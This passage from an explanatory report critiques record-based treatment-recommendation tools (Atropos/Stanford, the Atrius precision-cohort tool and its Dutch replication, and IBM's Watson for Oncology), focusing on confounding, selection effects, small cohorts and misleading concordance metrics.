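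The closest thing to an independent evaluation comes from Becaris Publishing, a medical journal publisher. In October 2026 it announced that it was reviewing a 1% sample of the library over 12 months. By mid-September it had accepted 68% of the findings it had evaluated, about the same as its usual acceptance rate. It rejected none for faulty statistical design and found that 4.4% had too few patients. It mostly asked for changes to the AI-written text. Becaris didn't state in the announcement how many findings it had evaluated. It also reviews findings for Atropos's users on request, so it is not fully independent.

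These results suggest that the analyses are done competently, but they are weak evidence of how often the findings are true, because peer reviewers cannot detect a confounder that nobody recorded. Negative controls could provide an estimate, which is more important because the library is so large. If a million of its comparisons involved treatments that made no difference, a 5% false positive rate would produce 50,000 false findings, and Stanford's earlier rate of 20% would produce 200,000.

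In one finding that Becaris accepted, people with a form of spinal arthritis and a previous heart rhythm problem had a rate of major cardiovascular events in the first year that was 1.1 percentage points lower on one class of drug than on another. The reviewers called the finding "exploratory", which is sensible for a subgroup result from a library of millions of results, but a doctor who sees only the 1.1-point difference may not treat it as exploratory.

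Some of the questions now come from the software. Atropos Health's *The Atropos Evidence Agent Will Deliver AI-powered Evidence within Physician Workflow* announced in March 2026 that a program already in use at Stanford reads the patient's record and offers evidence without waiting for a request. A Stanford doctor praised it for raising questions "which I might not have thought to ask". This could help a doctor who has overlooked something, but it also means that nobody starts with a doubt about a particular patient. In the earlier service, the physician at intake could test the definitions against that doubt.

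Automation could have given the girl's doctors an answer within their 24 hours, and each additional analysis costs far less than $550. Atrius Health's blood pressure and diabetes tool and Epic's Best Care Choices also work without an analyst for each question. Software can do some of the checking too. *ProCARE* (2026) presents a research system that requires each automated study to follow a formal specification, repairs code that violates it, and includes a claim in the report only if it can trace the claim to evidence. The system outperformed other AI systems at producing code that ran properly and claims that were traceable.

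A study can pass all those checks and still answer a question that the doctor did not mean to ask. Stanford's intake interview was meant to prevent this, and in the debrief the doctor could ask how far to trust the result. The team also told doctors when it could not answer their question from the records, which happened with 17 of the first 100 requests. An automated service can do the same only if its developers set limits on missing data, cohort size and overlap, and program the software to report that it has no answer when the data for a question fall outside those limits.

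## Atrius Health's blood pressure and diabetes tool, and its Dutch repeat

*Personalized treatment options for chronic diseases using precision cohort analytics* (Ng, Kartoun and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool built by IBM and Atrius Health, a large medical group in eastern Massachusetts. It needed only a few seconds of computing time, so a doctor could see the result during the visit, whereas doctors who used Stanford's service waited a median of five days for a report. The tool was faster because its task was narrower. Stanford's team took questions about any disease and defined the patients, treatments and outcomes afresh each time. The Atrius tool covered only high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and high cholesterol, and clinicians and data scientists settled the definitions for each disease in advance. The tool drew on the records of about 2.5 million patients, going back more than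 20 years.

### Visits that count as decisions

People live with these diseases for decades, so their records contain many visits when a doctor could have changed the treatment. The team counted each visit when the disease was out of control as a decision point. It left out patients under 18 and women who had been pregnant in the past year.

| | High blood pressure | Type 2 diabetes | High cholesterol |
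|---|---|---|---|
| Decision point | Second of two consecutive readings of at least 140 systolic or 90 diastolic, up to a year apart | Any visit after onset with an HbA1c of 7% or more in the past year | Any visit after diagnosis with LDL cholesterol above 130 in the past 420 days |
| Success | Next reading within a year is below 140/90 | First HbA1c after 90 to 365 days is below 7% | First LDL after 30 to 450 days is 130 or less |
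| Patients | 157,942 | 24,373 | 63,510 |
| Decision points | 733,300 | 171,203 | 561,971 |
| Decision points per patient | 4.6 | 7.0 | 8.8 |

(HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months.)

The team counted office visits in every department, including those to specialists, so a decision point was not always a visit at which anybody considered changing the treatment. For example, a man whose HbA1c was 7.4% in January, and who saw a dermatologist in February and an eye doctor in March, would supply two diabetes decision points. Both would be recorded as "no change", although neither doctor was treating his diabetes. If his next HbA1c test was in July, both would also have the same outcome. Counting such visits may be one reason why the patients' drugs stayed the same at 85% of the diabetes decision points and 94% of the cholesterol ones. For blood pressure the figure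 was 81%.

The follow-up period for blood pressure has a different flaw. If a patient changed drugs, the team ignored readings from the first 14 days, because a new drug needs time to work. If a patient did not change drugs, the team took the next reading, starting from day 0 according to one line of the paper and day 1 according to another. Suppose two patients both have a systolic pressure of 150 a week after the visit and 135 after a month. The patient who stayed on the same drug counts as a failure, and the one who changed counts as a success. The error can also favor staying on the same drug, but blood pressure often falls in the weeks after two high readings, so the rule probably makes changing drugs look more effective than it is. The team could have avoided this by using the same window for everyone.

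### Which characteristics matter

To compare treatments fairly, the tool had to account for what influenced the doctors' choices. Clinicians read the treatment guidelines for each disease and listed every acceptable drug and every patient characteristic that affects which drug the guidelines recommend. The tool used some of these characteristics, including the patient's current drugs, as filters that past patients had to match exactly.

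Software then extracted thousands of other variables from the records, covering diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. To find the useful ones, the team fitted 200 logistic regression models, each on a random 75% of the decision points, to predict whether the disease would come under control. The models used an L1 penalty, which shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables to exactly zero. The team kept a variable only if its weight was nonzero in at least 150 of the 200 models, which reduced the risk of selecting variables that looked useful in one sample by chance.

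Clinicians made the final selection of variables, considering whether each was nonsensical, a duplicate or impossible to modify. The third is a doubtful reason to exclude a variable, because something that can't be changed, such as a past stroke, may still affect both which drug a doctor chooses and how well the patient does. The comparison should therefore adjust for it.

The team also kept only decision points with no missing values, a simple rule that can discard a lot of data. If a model uses 30 variables and each is present 98% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of records are complete. Ng and colleagues report how many decision points remained but not how many they dropped. The remaining patients probably see doctors often and have many tests, and they may respond differently from people who come once a year. Measuring an outcome also requires a return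 visit. A patient who stopped a new drug because of dizziness and never came back has no follow-up reading, so their case cannot count against the drug.

### A distance learned from outcomes

Two patients can be alike for the purposes of blood pressure and very different for diabetes, so the team trained a separate similarity measure for each disease, on 50,000 randomly chosen decision points. The method is called locally supervised metric learning, and its formula is close to the Mahalanobis distance that Stanford used:

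D(xᵢ, xⱼ) = √((xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ W Wᵀ (xᵢ − xⱼ))

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the lists of values for two decision points, and W is a matrix of weights. In training, the software adjusts W to pull each decision point closer to neighbours with the same outcome and push it away from neighbours with a different outcome.

In the simplest case, W gives each feature its own weight. Suppose the team has rescaled systolic pressure and age to standard deviations, and their weights are 2 and 0.5. Two patients who differ by one standard deviation are 2 apart if they differ only in pressure and 0.5 apart if they differ only in age. If they differ by one standard deviation in both, the distance is √(2² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.06, so the age difference adds little.

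But a feature can predict who will do well without helping to choose a drug, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose drug A controls blood pressure in 70% of younger patients and 50% of older ones, drug B does the opposite, and doctors prescribe the two equally often in both age groups. Then 60% of each group reaches control. Age does not predict control by itself, so training would tend to give it little weight, even though it should determine the choice of drug. Exact-match filters help if the guidelines already mention the feature. A tool meant to find differences that guidelines miss needs a distance measure that accounts for treatment, such as the separate measures that Rinott and colleagues built for each drug.

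Weights can also come from clinicians' judgement. *Using Domain Knowledge and Data-Driven Insights for Patient Similarity Analytics* (Oei, Fang and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 169,434 patients at seven clinics in Singapore. Two physicians labelled 2,240 pairs of patients as similar or dissimilar, and the team learned its weights from the pairs on which the physicians agreed. The team also grouped test results by clinical thresholds. Because systolic pressures of 150 and 175 are both high, the measure treats them as more alike than 150 and 125, although both pairs differ by 25. Unlike the Atrius data, the Singapore data included drug doses.

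Oei and colleagues compared their measure with the type of learned distance used at Atrius, which they trained on whether patients developed complications such as heart disease. In all seven disease groups, their measure was better at retrieving patients whose complications matched the index patient's. From each list of 20 patients, the two physicians also tried to pick out the ten that the measure had retrieved, and their picks agreed substantially with the measure's (a kappa of 0.746, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the task was fairly easy because the other ten patients were random. Neither test examined whether the measure leads to better treatment comparisons.

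### From 733,000 decision points to 15,000

The tool assembled a cohort of similar patients on the spot for each index patient, which its makers called a precision cohort. The cohort consisted of decision points, so the same person could appear in it several times.

In the paper's example, the index patient had high blood pressure and the search began with about 733,000 decision points. Setting aside 50,000 for training should have left about 683,000, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Exact matching on the filters reduced the 733,000 to about 130,000. Many were still not very similar to the index patient, so the tool ranked them by distance and kept those with a score below 0.7. That left about 15,000, or 2% of the original number.

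The team chose the cut-off by weighing the size of the cohort against covariate balance, which measures how alike the treatment groups were before treatment. For each characteristic,

standardised bias = (average in the changed group − average in the unchanged group) / standard deviation in the changed group

If systolic pressure averaged 152.3 among patients who changed treatment and 152.0 among those who did not, with a standard deviation of 10, the bias would be 0.03. The example cohort's bias was below 0.03, well below the 0.1 that researchers often accept. A looser cut-off would have included more varied patients and made the balance worse.

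However, this check puts every treatment change into one group, while the doctor sees each drug separately. Suppose half of the patients who changed treatment added drug A and started at an average of 156, and the other half added drug B and started at 148. Together they average 152, the same as the unchanged group, so the balance looks perfect. But the patients on A started 8 points higher than those on B, so A will look like the weaker drug. The check should have covered each pair of options that a doctor might compare. Even then, it would include only recorded characteristics, and Stanford's negative controls showed how many false effects can remain after matching on those.

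Finally, the tool grouped the cohort by treatment decision. For each group, it calculated the percentage whose disease came under control and the difference from the group whose treatment stayed the same. It tested each difference with a chi-squared test, using a Bonferroni correction to limit false positives from making many comparisons for one patient. The correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons, a difference needs a p-value below 0.0025.

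It does not account for the same patient appearing more than once. A chi-squared test assumes that observations are independent, but a woman whose blood pressure was hard to control in March will probably be hard to treat in September too. If each patient contributes m decision points whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average rises by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 4.6 decision points per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.1, and the corrected confidence interval is about 1.4 times as wide as one that assumes independence. The effect is smaller if a patient's decision points fall into different treatment groups. Some differences that the tool labelled significant would probably not be significant after this correction.

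### What doctors saw

A frame inside the patient's electronic record showed the result as a Sankey diagram, a chart of bands whose thickness shows how many cases follow each route. A black bar on the left represented the whole cohort, and one band for each treatment decision led from it to a green end (under control) or a red end (not under control). Each label gave the drug, a plus or minus sign for starting or stopping it, and the percentage of decision points that ended under control. The grey band for "no change" ran through the middle. Options with better results were green and above it, and those with worse results were red and below it. Darker shades marked significant differences.

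Ng and colleagues write that the analysis is meant to supplement guidelines and does not recommend actions, but its colours and layout rank the options.

The shading can mislead, because a significant result for one patient and not another does not establish that a drug's effect differs between them. The paper shows two patients who were both over 60 and taking lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. For one of them, adding either amlodipine or a thiazide diuretic was significantly better than no change. For the other, only adding hydrochlorothiazide, a thiazide, was significantly better. The two patients may need different treatment, but amlodipine could also have fallen short of significance because fewer of the second patient's matches had taken it. To show that the two patients should get different drugs, the team would have had to test whether amlodipine's effect differed between the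 two cohorts.

Primary care doctors used the blood pressure and diabetes versions during visits in a pilot. pharmaphorum's *IBM Watson and Atrius to encourage patient-doctor dialogue* had described a plan to deploy the software across all 29 Atrius practices, which had 875 physicians and about 675,000 patients. Ng and colleagues report that the doctors in the pilot understood the diagram accurately. They do not report how many doctors took part, how often the doctors looked at it, or whether it changed prescriptions or blood pressures. They say the tool's effect on patients' health still needs a prospective evaluation.

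### How often a better option turned up

Instead of running a trial, the team tested the tool on past decision points as if each were a new visit. At most of them, at least one option had a significantly higher control rate than leaving the drugs unchanged. In *Precision population analytics*, a companion paper from the same project, Tang, Miller and colleagues (2021) compared the best option with the treatment each patient actually received and estimated how many patients would have reached control on the best option.

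| | High blood pressure | Type 2 diabetes | High cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an option significantly better than no change | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Had an option significantly better than the treatment given | 66.8% | 59.0% | 83.5% |
| Actual control rate | 48.0% | 22.5% | 31.7% |
| Estimated control rate with the best option | 65.1% | 37.7% | 75.3% |

Atrius could use such estimates for management as well as for individual patients. *Precision Population Analytics*, a webinar page from the American Medical Informatics Association, describes reports on how well the whole organisation could perform if every patient received the best option.

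These are large gains. For blood pressure, another 17 patients in every 100 would reach control. But part of the gain has little to do with similar patients. The largest groups were people taking no drug for the condition, and they were the most likely to have a better option. For someone with untreated high LDL cholesterol, that option is usually a statin, which any doctor already knows. Patients on atorvastatin or rosuvastatin, the strongest statins, had a better option less often. The analysis is therefore good evidence that many patients were undertreated, though some may have declined a drug or been trying diet and exercise first. It is much weaker evidence that the tool can choose between drugs for a particular person.

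The data did not include doses, so a patient whose doctor doubled the dose is counted as "no change", which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Suppose that 70 of 100 "no change" patients kept the same treatment and 40% of them reached control, while the other 30 had their dose raised and 60% of them reached control. The grey band would show (28 + 18)/100 = 46%. If 55% of patients reached control after adding a second drug, the display would show that option in green as 9 points better than no change. Raising the dose would have worked better still, with one fewer pill, but the display cannot show that option.

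The definition of success also leaves out side effects, because it requires only that one reading fall below a threshold. The most common switch between diabetes drugs of the same class was from glyburide to glipizide or glimepiride. Doctors often make this switch because glyburide is more likely to cause dangerously low blood sugar, especially in older people. The switch can help the patient without changing HbA1c.

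### The best of many noisy averages

Choosing the option with the highest observed control rate overstates the gain, even if doctors had assigned treatments at random. Suppose ten options each have a true control rate of 50%, and 50 similar patients have tried each one. The standard error of each observed rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points. On average, the highest of the ten observed rates will be about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the "best" option will appear to control 61% of patients, an 11-point gain due entirely to chance. With 500 patients per option, the false gain shrinks to 3.4 points.

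Requiring significance prevents many false winners but exaggerates the benefit of real ones. For example, suppose one of ten options really achieves control in 60% of patients, against a well-measured 50% with no change. With 50 patients and a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons, an option has to reach about 70% to count as significant. Whenever this option passes, its advantage over no change therefore appears at least twice as large as it is.

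An Atrius cohort of 15,000 has plenty of patients for the common options but few for the less common ones. If 81% of its decision points involved no change, as in the data overall, only about 2,850 remain for all the other options together. Across all the blood pressure data, the team counted 3,966 distinct treatment decisions, and 60% of these occurred only once. A search for the highest rate favours options with few patients because their rates vary most.

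The remedy is to choose the best option using half of the patients and measure its control rate in the other half. In the example with ten equal options, the chosen option's rate would fall back to 50% on average in the second half. Correcting the 65.1% estimate in a similar way would show how much of the 17-point gain came from selection. This correction would not remove confounding by indication, which affects both halves equally.

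The team's replay of past visits also needs checking for leakage. It removed the decision point under study but left in the same patient's other decision points, which tend to be among the closest matches. Three or four of these barely change the percentages in a cohort of 15,000, but they could make up a quarter of a cohort of 15. The team also selected its 50,000 training examples at random by decision point rather than by patient, so the same patient's data could help train the distance measure and then appear in the search. The safe procedure is to keep all of a patient's decision points together.

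The replay also let a visit in 2006 draw on patients treated in 2017, so the tool might not have been able to offer the analysis's better option at the time of the visit. A stricter replay would search only records that existed on the day of the visit. It could then check calibration for the treatment each patient received, which neither the 75% nor the 65.1% figure measures.

Ng and colleagues acknowledge that their list of confounders may be incomplete, and say that information on patients' social circumstances and whether they took their pills would help. Old records may contain outdated practice, so they limited the years of data and considered only drugs in current guidelines. All the data came from one health system, so they call for independent tests elsewhere.

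### The Dutch repeat

In *Deriving Treatment Decision Support From Dutch Electronic Health Records*, Pinho, Meijer and de Graaf (2024) rebuilt the method with data from Dutch general practices. They used the records of 11,490 people diagnosed with type 2 diabetes between 2012 and 2014 and followed them for up to five years.

The team made some sensible changes. It counted lifestyle advice as a treatment, and it added mobility and mental state to the filters after a general practitioner suggested that they also affect the choice of treatment. The team acknowledges that it chose the relevant diagnosis codes by intuition. It also handled missing data differently, dropping any variable that was missing in more than 20% of cases and filling the remaining gaps with values from the two most similar cases. This keeps patients whom the Atrius method would have discarded, but it treats estimated values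 as measurements.

The Dutch repeat worked technically, but it had too few patients. The team found 17,328 decision points based on HbA1c, about a tenth of the number at Atrius. After setting some aside for training, it had 12,129 left to search. Only ten of the groups defined by the exact-match filters contained more than 200 decision points, whereas the 75 largest diabetes groups at Atrius all did. In the Dutch examples, most of the apparently better options were not significantly better.

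To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% control to 60%, a comparison needs nearly 400 decision points in each group, or about 650 with a Bonferroni correction for ten options. In the whole Dutch search set, untreated patients started metformin, the usual first drug for diabetes, at 370 decision points and lifestyle advice alone at 98. These were too few even before the tool narrowed them to people resembling one index patient. Pinho and colleagues estimate that the method needs at least ten times as much data. About a million people in the Netherlands have type 2 diabetes, so enough patients exist, but their records are spread across many separate systems.

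The Atrius team counted ten times as many decision points as the Dutch team, with only about twice as many diabetes patients. The gap is partly due to how the teams counted. The Dutch team dated each decision point by a blood test, while the Atrius team could count several visits after the same test. The Atrius total therefore overstates how much independent evidence that tool had.

The learned distance also added very little. The Dutch team tested whether a decision point's nearest neighbours could predict its outcome, and scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted cases that were right with the share of real cases that were found. Ordinary distances scored 0.606 and learned ones 0.613. If F1 refers to a single outcome, as it usually does, predicting that everyone will reach control would score 0.61, and predicting that nobody will would score 0.72. The neighbours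 therefore seem to have been almost no help in predicting who would do well. More data would narrow the confidence intervals, but might not make these neighbours any better at predicting outcomes.

The team then repeated the analysis with fasting glucose, another measure of blood sugar, which gave it 41,014 decision points. The results should have been broadly similar, but some of them reversed:

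| Treatment decision | Under control by HbA1c | Under control by fasting glucose |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 44% | 23% |
| Untreated patient starts metformin | 58% | 17% |
| Lifestyle advice added to metformin | 65% | 10% |

Starting metformin appears worse than changing nothing when outcomes are measured by fasting glucose. Trials have shown that metformin lowers blood sugar, so the comparison must be flawed. The percentages cover the whole search set, without matching to an index patient. The most likely explanation is confounding by indication, with doctors starting the drug in people whose glucose was higher or rising. Pinho and colleagues note that their glucose threshold may be stricter than their HbA1c threshold. That could explain why all the rates are lower, but not why the order changed.

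The lifestyle figures are especially doubtful because doctors often record such advice only in free text, or not at all. In the HbA1c data, the most common change, with 1,324 decision points, was from metformin with lifestyle advice to metformin alone. Since doctors rarely withdraw lifestyle advice from patients with diabetes, probably nobody entered it again, and the software counted the missing entry as a treatment decision.

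### Patients with few matches

The Dutch shortage affected nearly everyone in the data, but even the much larger Atrius database had few similar patients for some people. Its exact-match filters for blood pressure produced 32,656 groups. The ten largest contained 40% of all decision points, while 70% of the groups had fewer than five decision points each. Those small groups together must account for between 3% and 13% of all decision points, and the tool has almost no similar patients to compare in them.

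Suppose a tool does find 15 similar patients who took a drug, and nine of them did well. It can show a success rate of 60%, the same as it would show for 900 out of 1,500, but the two figures mean very different things:

| Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 15 | 60% | 36% to 80% |
| 90 of 150 | 60% | 52% to 67% |
| 900 of 1,500 | 60% | 57% to 62% |

Results from 15 patients are consistent with the drug failing in most people like the index patient or working in four out of five. A comparison of two drugs would be even less certain. Suppose eight of the 15 had taken one drug, with six successes, and seven had taken another, with three successes. The display would show success rates of 75% and 43%, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten if the drugs were equally good.

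Small numbers can also make a treatment look less effective for a minority than it is. Among Atrius patients on no blood pressure drug, Ng and colleagues found that 70% of decision points for black patients had a significantly better option, a lower share than for most other untreated patients. They suggest blood pressure may be harder to control in this group, which agrees with earlier research. But a smaller group produces fewer significant results even if the drugs work equally well. The size of the improvement, with its confidence interval, would help to tell these explanations apart.

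As at Stanford, the patients with the fewest matches are often those who most need the tool's help. Loosening the filters enlarges their cohorts but brings in less similar patients. Ng and colleagues suggest using every decision point and giving more weight to the more similar ones. This also brings in less similar patients, but they count for less. Pooling records from several health systems can add matches without loosening the filters, but Ng and colleagues note that it can also add new confounders, because patients and practices differ between systems.

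Loosening a filter can also hide the shortage. The Dutch data did not include ethnicity, so a tool built on them could not match on it. A drug might, for example, control blood sugar in 60% of the majority but only 40% of a small minority, who make up 15 of the 1,500 people in a cohort. For an index patient from that minority, the display would show a success rate of about 60% with a narrow confidence interval, without warning the doctor that the true rate for that group was 40%. A filter on ethnicity would leave only 15 matches and a very wide interval, which would at least show the doctor how little evidence there was for such patients.

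## Watson for Oncology, trained on invented cases and a few specialists' choices

When a database holds too few patients like the index patient, a doctor can still ask a specialist. IBM, which helped build the Atrius tool, also sold a cancer product, Watson for Oncology, that worked roughly this way. It ranked treatments for an individual patient, and it learned its rankings from specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It did not look up similar patients or compare their outcomes, although some customers thought it did. The head of a New Jersey hospital group, for example, believed its database showed which colon cancer treatments had worked best around the world.

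The important difference between Watson and the Atrius tool is the training label, the answer that a program learns to reproduce for each case. The Atrius label was an outcome, such as whether a patient's blood pressure came under control, while Watson's was the treatment that a specialist preferred. Training on outcomes can in principle reveal that a popular treatment works badly, but training on specialists' preferences cannot, because their choices are taken as the right answers.

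### How the specialists taught it

Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a republished investigation by the medical news site STAT, describes a training session on bladder cancer in which five IBM engineers met with a surgeon, a radiation oncologist and a specialist in cancer drugs. One question was what to recommend when cancer remained after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder rarely cured such patients, and the group also considered more chemotherapy combined with radiation.

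Watson showed recommended treatments in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red, so the doctors had to settle on a colour for each option. The radiation oncologist objected that they had no randomised trial to support many of these decisions. The same green label could therefore mark a choice based on good trials or, where there were none, a specialist's opinion.

Watson also displayed published studies beside its advice, but it found them in a separate search and did not base its ranking on them. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, noticed that Watson recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for some patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only for patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, and the study Watson displayed as support was about such patients.

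Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the hospital's influence a "very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials. Experience does have some value as evidence, since a doctor who has treated thousands of patients has seen the outcomes of many of them. But a doctor's memory of who did well on which drug is subject to confounding by indication, just as a database is, and nobody can adjust a memory for severity or check it against negative controls.

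### The internal documents

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported on slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented in June and July 2017. According to the slides, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Norden largely blamed the training. One or two doctors had taught the system about each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, which were patients they had invented. The number of cases ranged from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer, and IBM had chosen these numbers without advice from statisticians. Some of the system's advice departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which many American oncologists follow.

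A set of 106 cases is very small for this purpose. Seven yes-or-no features, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, already produce 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so most real patients would differ from every training case and the software would have to extrapolate. More cases would have reduced this problem but not the dependence on one or two people. If a single doctor labels 10,000 cases, the software learns that doctor's preferences more precisely, including any that most colleagues would reject. Several specialists would have to label the same cases independently to reveal those preferences.

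The best-known example in the slides is a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. At the time, the drug's American label carried a boxed warning, the most serious kind, against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. A fixed rule could have removed bevacizumab from this patient's options before Watson ranked them.

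Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation came from system testing and that no real patient had received it. IBM told Fortune that the report was neither accurate nor timely (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). The company said it had released 11 software updates in the past year and that the product had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. Testing is meant to find dangerous advice, and the slides did not mention any harm to patients.

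Still, Watson gave similar advice for a real patient's record. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, describe a patient in Thailand with advanced lung cancer for whom Watson suggested chemotherapy plus bevacizumab. A panel of oncologists rejected this because of the risk of bleeding and the cost. The treating doctors had chosen another treatment without seeing Watson's advice. The paper doesn't report whether the patient was already bleeding.

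IBM had also given a misleading account of the training. In 2018 a senior vice president said that Watson had taken in all of the cancer centre's data on past patients and their outcomes. Nigam Shah, who helped run Stanford's consultation service, told STAT that people believed they were getting the consensus of the whole hospital when they were getting the consensus of a small group within it. This matters because a doctor will reasonably give more weight to the outcomes of thousands of patients than to the opinion of two specialists in New York.

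### The case for invented patients

Memorial Sloan Kettering said that it started with real patients' records in 2014, but that IBM decided invented cases were more suitable. The hospital said this was because standards of care were changing so fast that old records did not always reflect them, and because invented cases could include a wider range of treatments than its own patients had received.

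Both reasons have some merit. A specialist can write a case for a new drug the day after a trial's results are published, when the hospital may have no records of patients who have taken it. A specialist can also describe a combination of illnesses that a hospital sees once in ten years. Outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, because survival after early cancer takes years to measure and comparing treatments requires many patients. Lynda Chin, who led a separate Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, told STAT that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were not very many. That project cost $60 million over more than three years before the hospital shelved it.

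In practice Watson was slower to keep up with new evidence than it should have been. Mark Kris, the lead trainer, admitted that updating it was a struggle. One conference presentation had changed the treatment of metastatic lung cancer worldwide within a week, but the team still had to add new literature and new cases before Watson's advice could change. Norden's slides also described the system as slow to follow new research and guidelines.

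The second benefit has an inherent limit, because an invented patient has no outcome. Suppose a specialist writes a case about a 70-year-old woman with ovarian cancer and failing kidneys, and marks drug A in green. The case fills a gap in the training data, so Watson would give a confident answer, but it contains no evidence that drug A works in such women. In a database of real patients, the same gap would show up as a lack of overlap, and a well-designed recommender would decline to compare the drugs.

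Using real patients would not have solved the main problem with the training cases, although critics concentrated on the patients being invented. STAT's earlier investigation reported that the bladder cancer team planned to add real cases in later sessions. Doctors would still have chosen the right answer for each case, whatever had happened to the patient. Norden proposed two remedies. Adding more cases that reflected the hospital's practice would have kept doctors' choices as the labels. The other remedy was to base the advice on standard guidelines, adapt it for each country and mark the hospital's own preferences as such. This would not have added outcomes either, but it would have let a doctor in Seoul see which recommendations were based on a guideline and which on local opinion in New York.

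### What 93% agreement meant

IBM's main published evidence for Watson was how often it agreed with doctors' choices. The best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), compared Watson with a panel of specialists at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, on 638 breast cancers and reported agreement in 93% of cases.

Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, criticized how this figure was produced. The panel had made its choices between 2014 and 2016, and Watson gave its advice in 2016, when newer treatments were available. The team therefore asked the panel to reconsider its choices without seeing Watson's answers, but only in the cases where the two had disagreed. Agreement rose from 73% as about three quarters of the disagreements became agreements. The panel did not review the cases where it had already agreed with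 Watson, so none of those could become disagreements. If it had reviewed them and changed its choice in one in ten, the final figure would have been about 86%.

The definition of a match was also broad. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and a treatment in either of the first two categories counted as a match. In the original comparison, the panel's choice was among the recommended treatments in only 46% of cases. Coiera points out that a longer list of treatments for consideration makes a match easier. If ten treatments are plausible for a patient and Watson puts four of them in the first two categories, a treatment picked at random from the ten would match 40% of the time.

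Two doctors had also read each record and typed in the features that Watson needed. Nobody tested whether they would have entered the same case in the same way, so it is unclear how much Watson's recommendations depended on their reading of the records. Three authors worked for IBM Watson Health, including Norden, whose 2017 slides described IBM's concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

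### Agreement in other countries

Hospitals elsewhere reported very different figures. At Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, doctors agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases and dropped the project. A director there complained that it relied too heavily on American studies. The detailed studies come mainly from East Asia. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) and *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) both come from one hospital in Incheon, South Korea. In China, *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) covers stomach cancer in Qingdao, and *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) covers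 bowel cancer in Wenzhou. In all four studies, researchers entered the cases of past or current patients into Watson and compared its advice with the choice of a specialist team.

| Study | Cancer | Patients | Matched a "recommended" treatment | Matched either top category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somashekhar and colleagues, India | Breast | 638 | 46% | 73%, then 93% after the second look |
| Kim and colleagues, South Korea | Bowel | 69 | 46% | 87% |
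| Choi and colleagues, South Korea | Stomach | 65 | 42% | 88% |
| Mao and colleagues, China | Bowel | 175 | 44% | 67% |
| Tian and colleagues, China | Stomach | 235 | 43% | 54% |

The doctors' choice was among Watson's recommended treatments in 42% to 46% of cases in every study. Nearly all the difference between the high and low figures comes from the treatments listed for consideration, and so partly from whether that list included the treatment local doctors preferred.

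In the Qingdao study, doctors gave 55 patients SOX, a drug combination that is common in China but that Watson did not offer. Tian and colleagues calculate that listing SOX as a reasonable alternative would have raised agreement from 54.5% to 77.9% without changing any patient's treatment. In 38 stomach cancer cases in Incheon, doctors chose a treatment that Watson did not recommend. In 19 of these, they chose S-1, one of the two drugs in SOX, given alone after surgery. This treatment is routine in Korea but not in the United States. Some other disagreements arose because Korea's national insurance did not cover the drug that Watson recommended.

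Agreement also varies within China, so national custom cannot fully explain the differences. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement on bowel cancer at a hospital in Shanghai, against 67% in Wenzhou. Different patients, software versions and hospital habits could all contribute.

Doctors' choices and software recommendations can also differ when both follow the evidence. Kim and colleagues found that the hospital team's choices fitted the NCCN guidelines in 97% of cases and Watson's in 88%, yet the team's choice was among Watson's recommended treatments less than half the time. The guidelines often allow several treatments, and the team and Watson ranked them differently.

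### Why agreement is not benefit

In some cases where Watson and clinicians disagreed, Watson's advice may have been better. Several studies had found that the standard drug fluorouracil does not help patients with stage II colon cancer whose tumours have a genetic feature called high microsatellite instability. For these patients Watson recommended monitoring without chemotherapy. Kim and colleagues say that most clinicians might still prescribe chemotherapy if a patient had other risk factors. Each such disagreement lowers Watson's concordance score.

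Concordance with doctors' choices can rank a worse program above a better one. Suppose that each of 100 patients has one best treatment, and that doctors choose it for 80 of them. A program that always copies the doctors has a concordance of 100% but is right for only 80 patients. A program that is right for 90 patients can match the doctors in at most 90 cases, and perhaps in only 70. The same objection applies to any recommender scored against past prescriptions.

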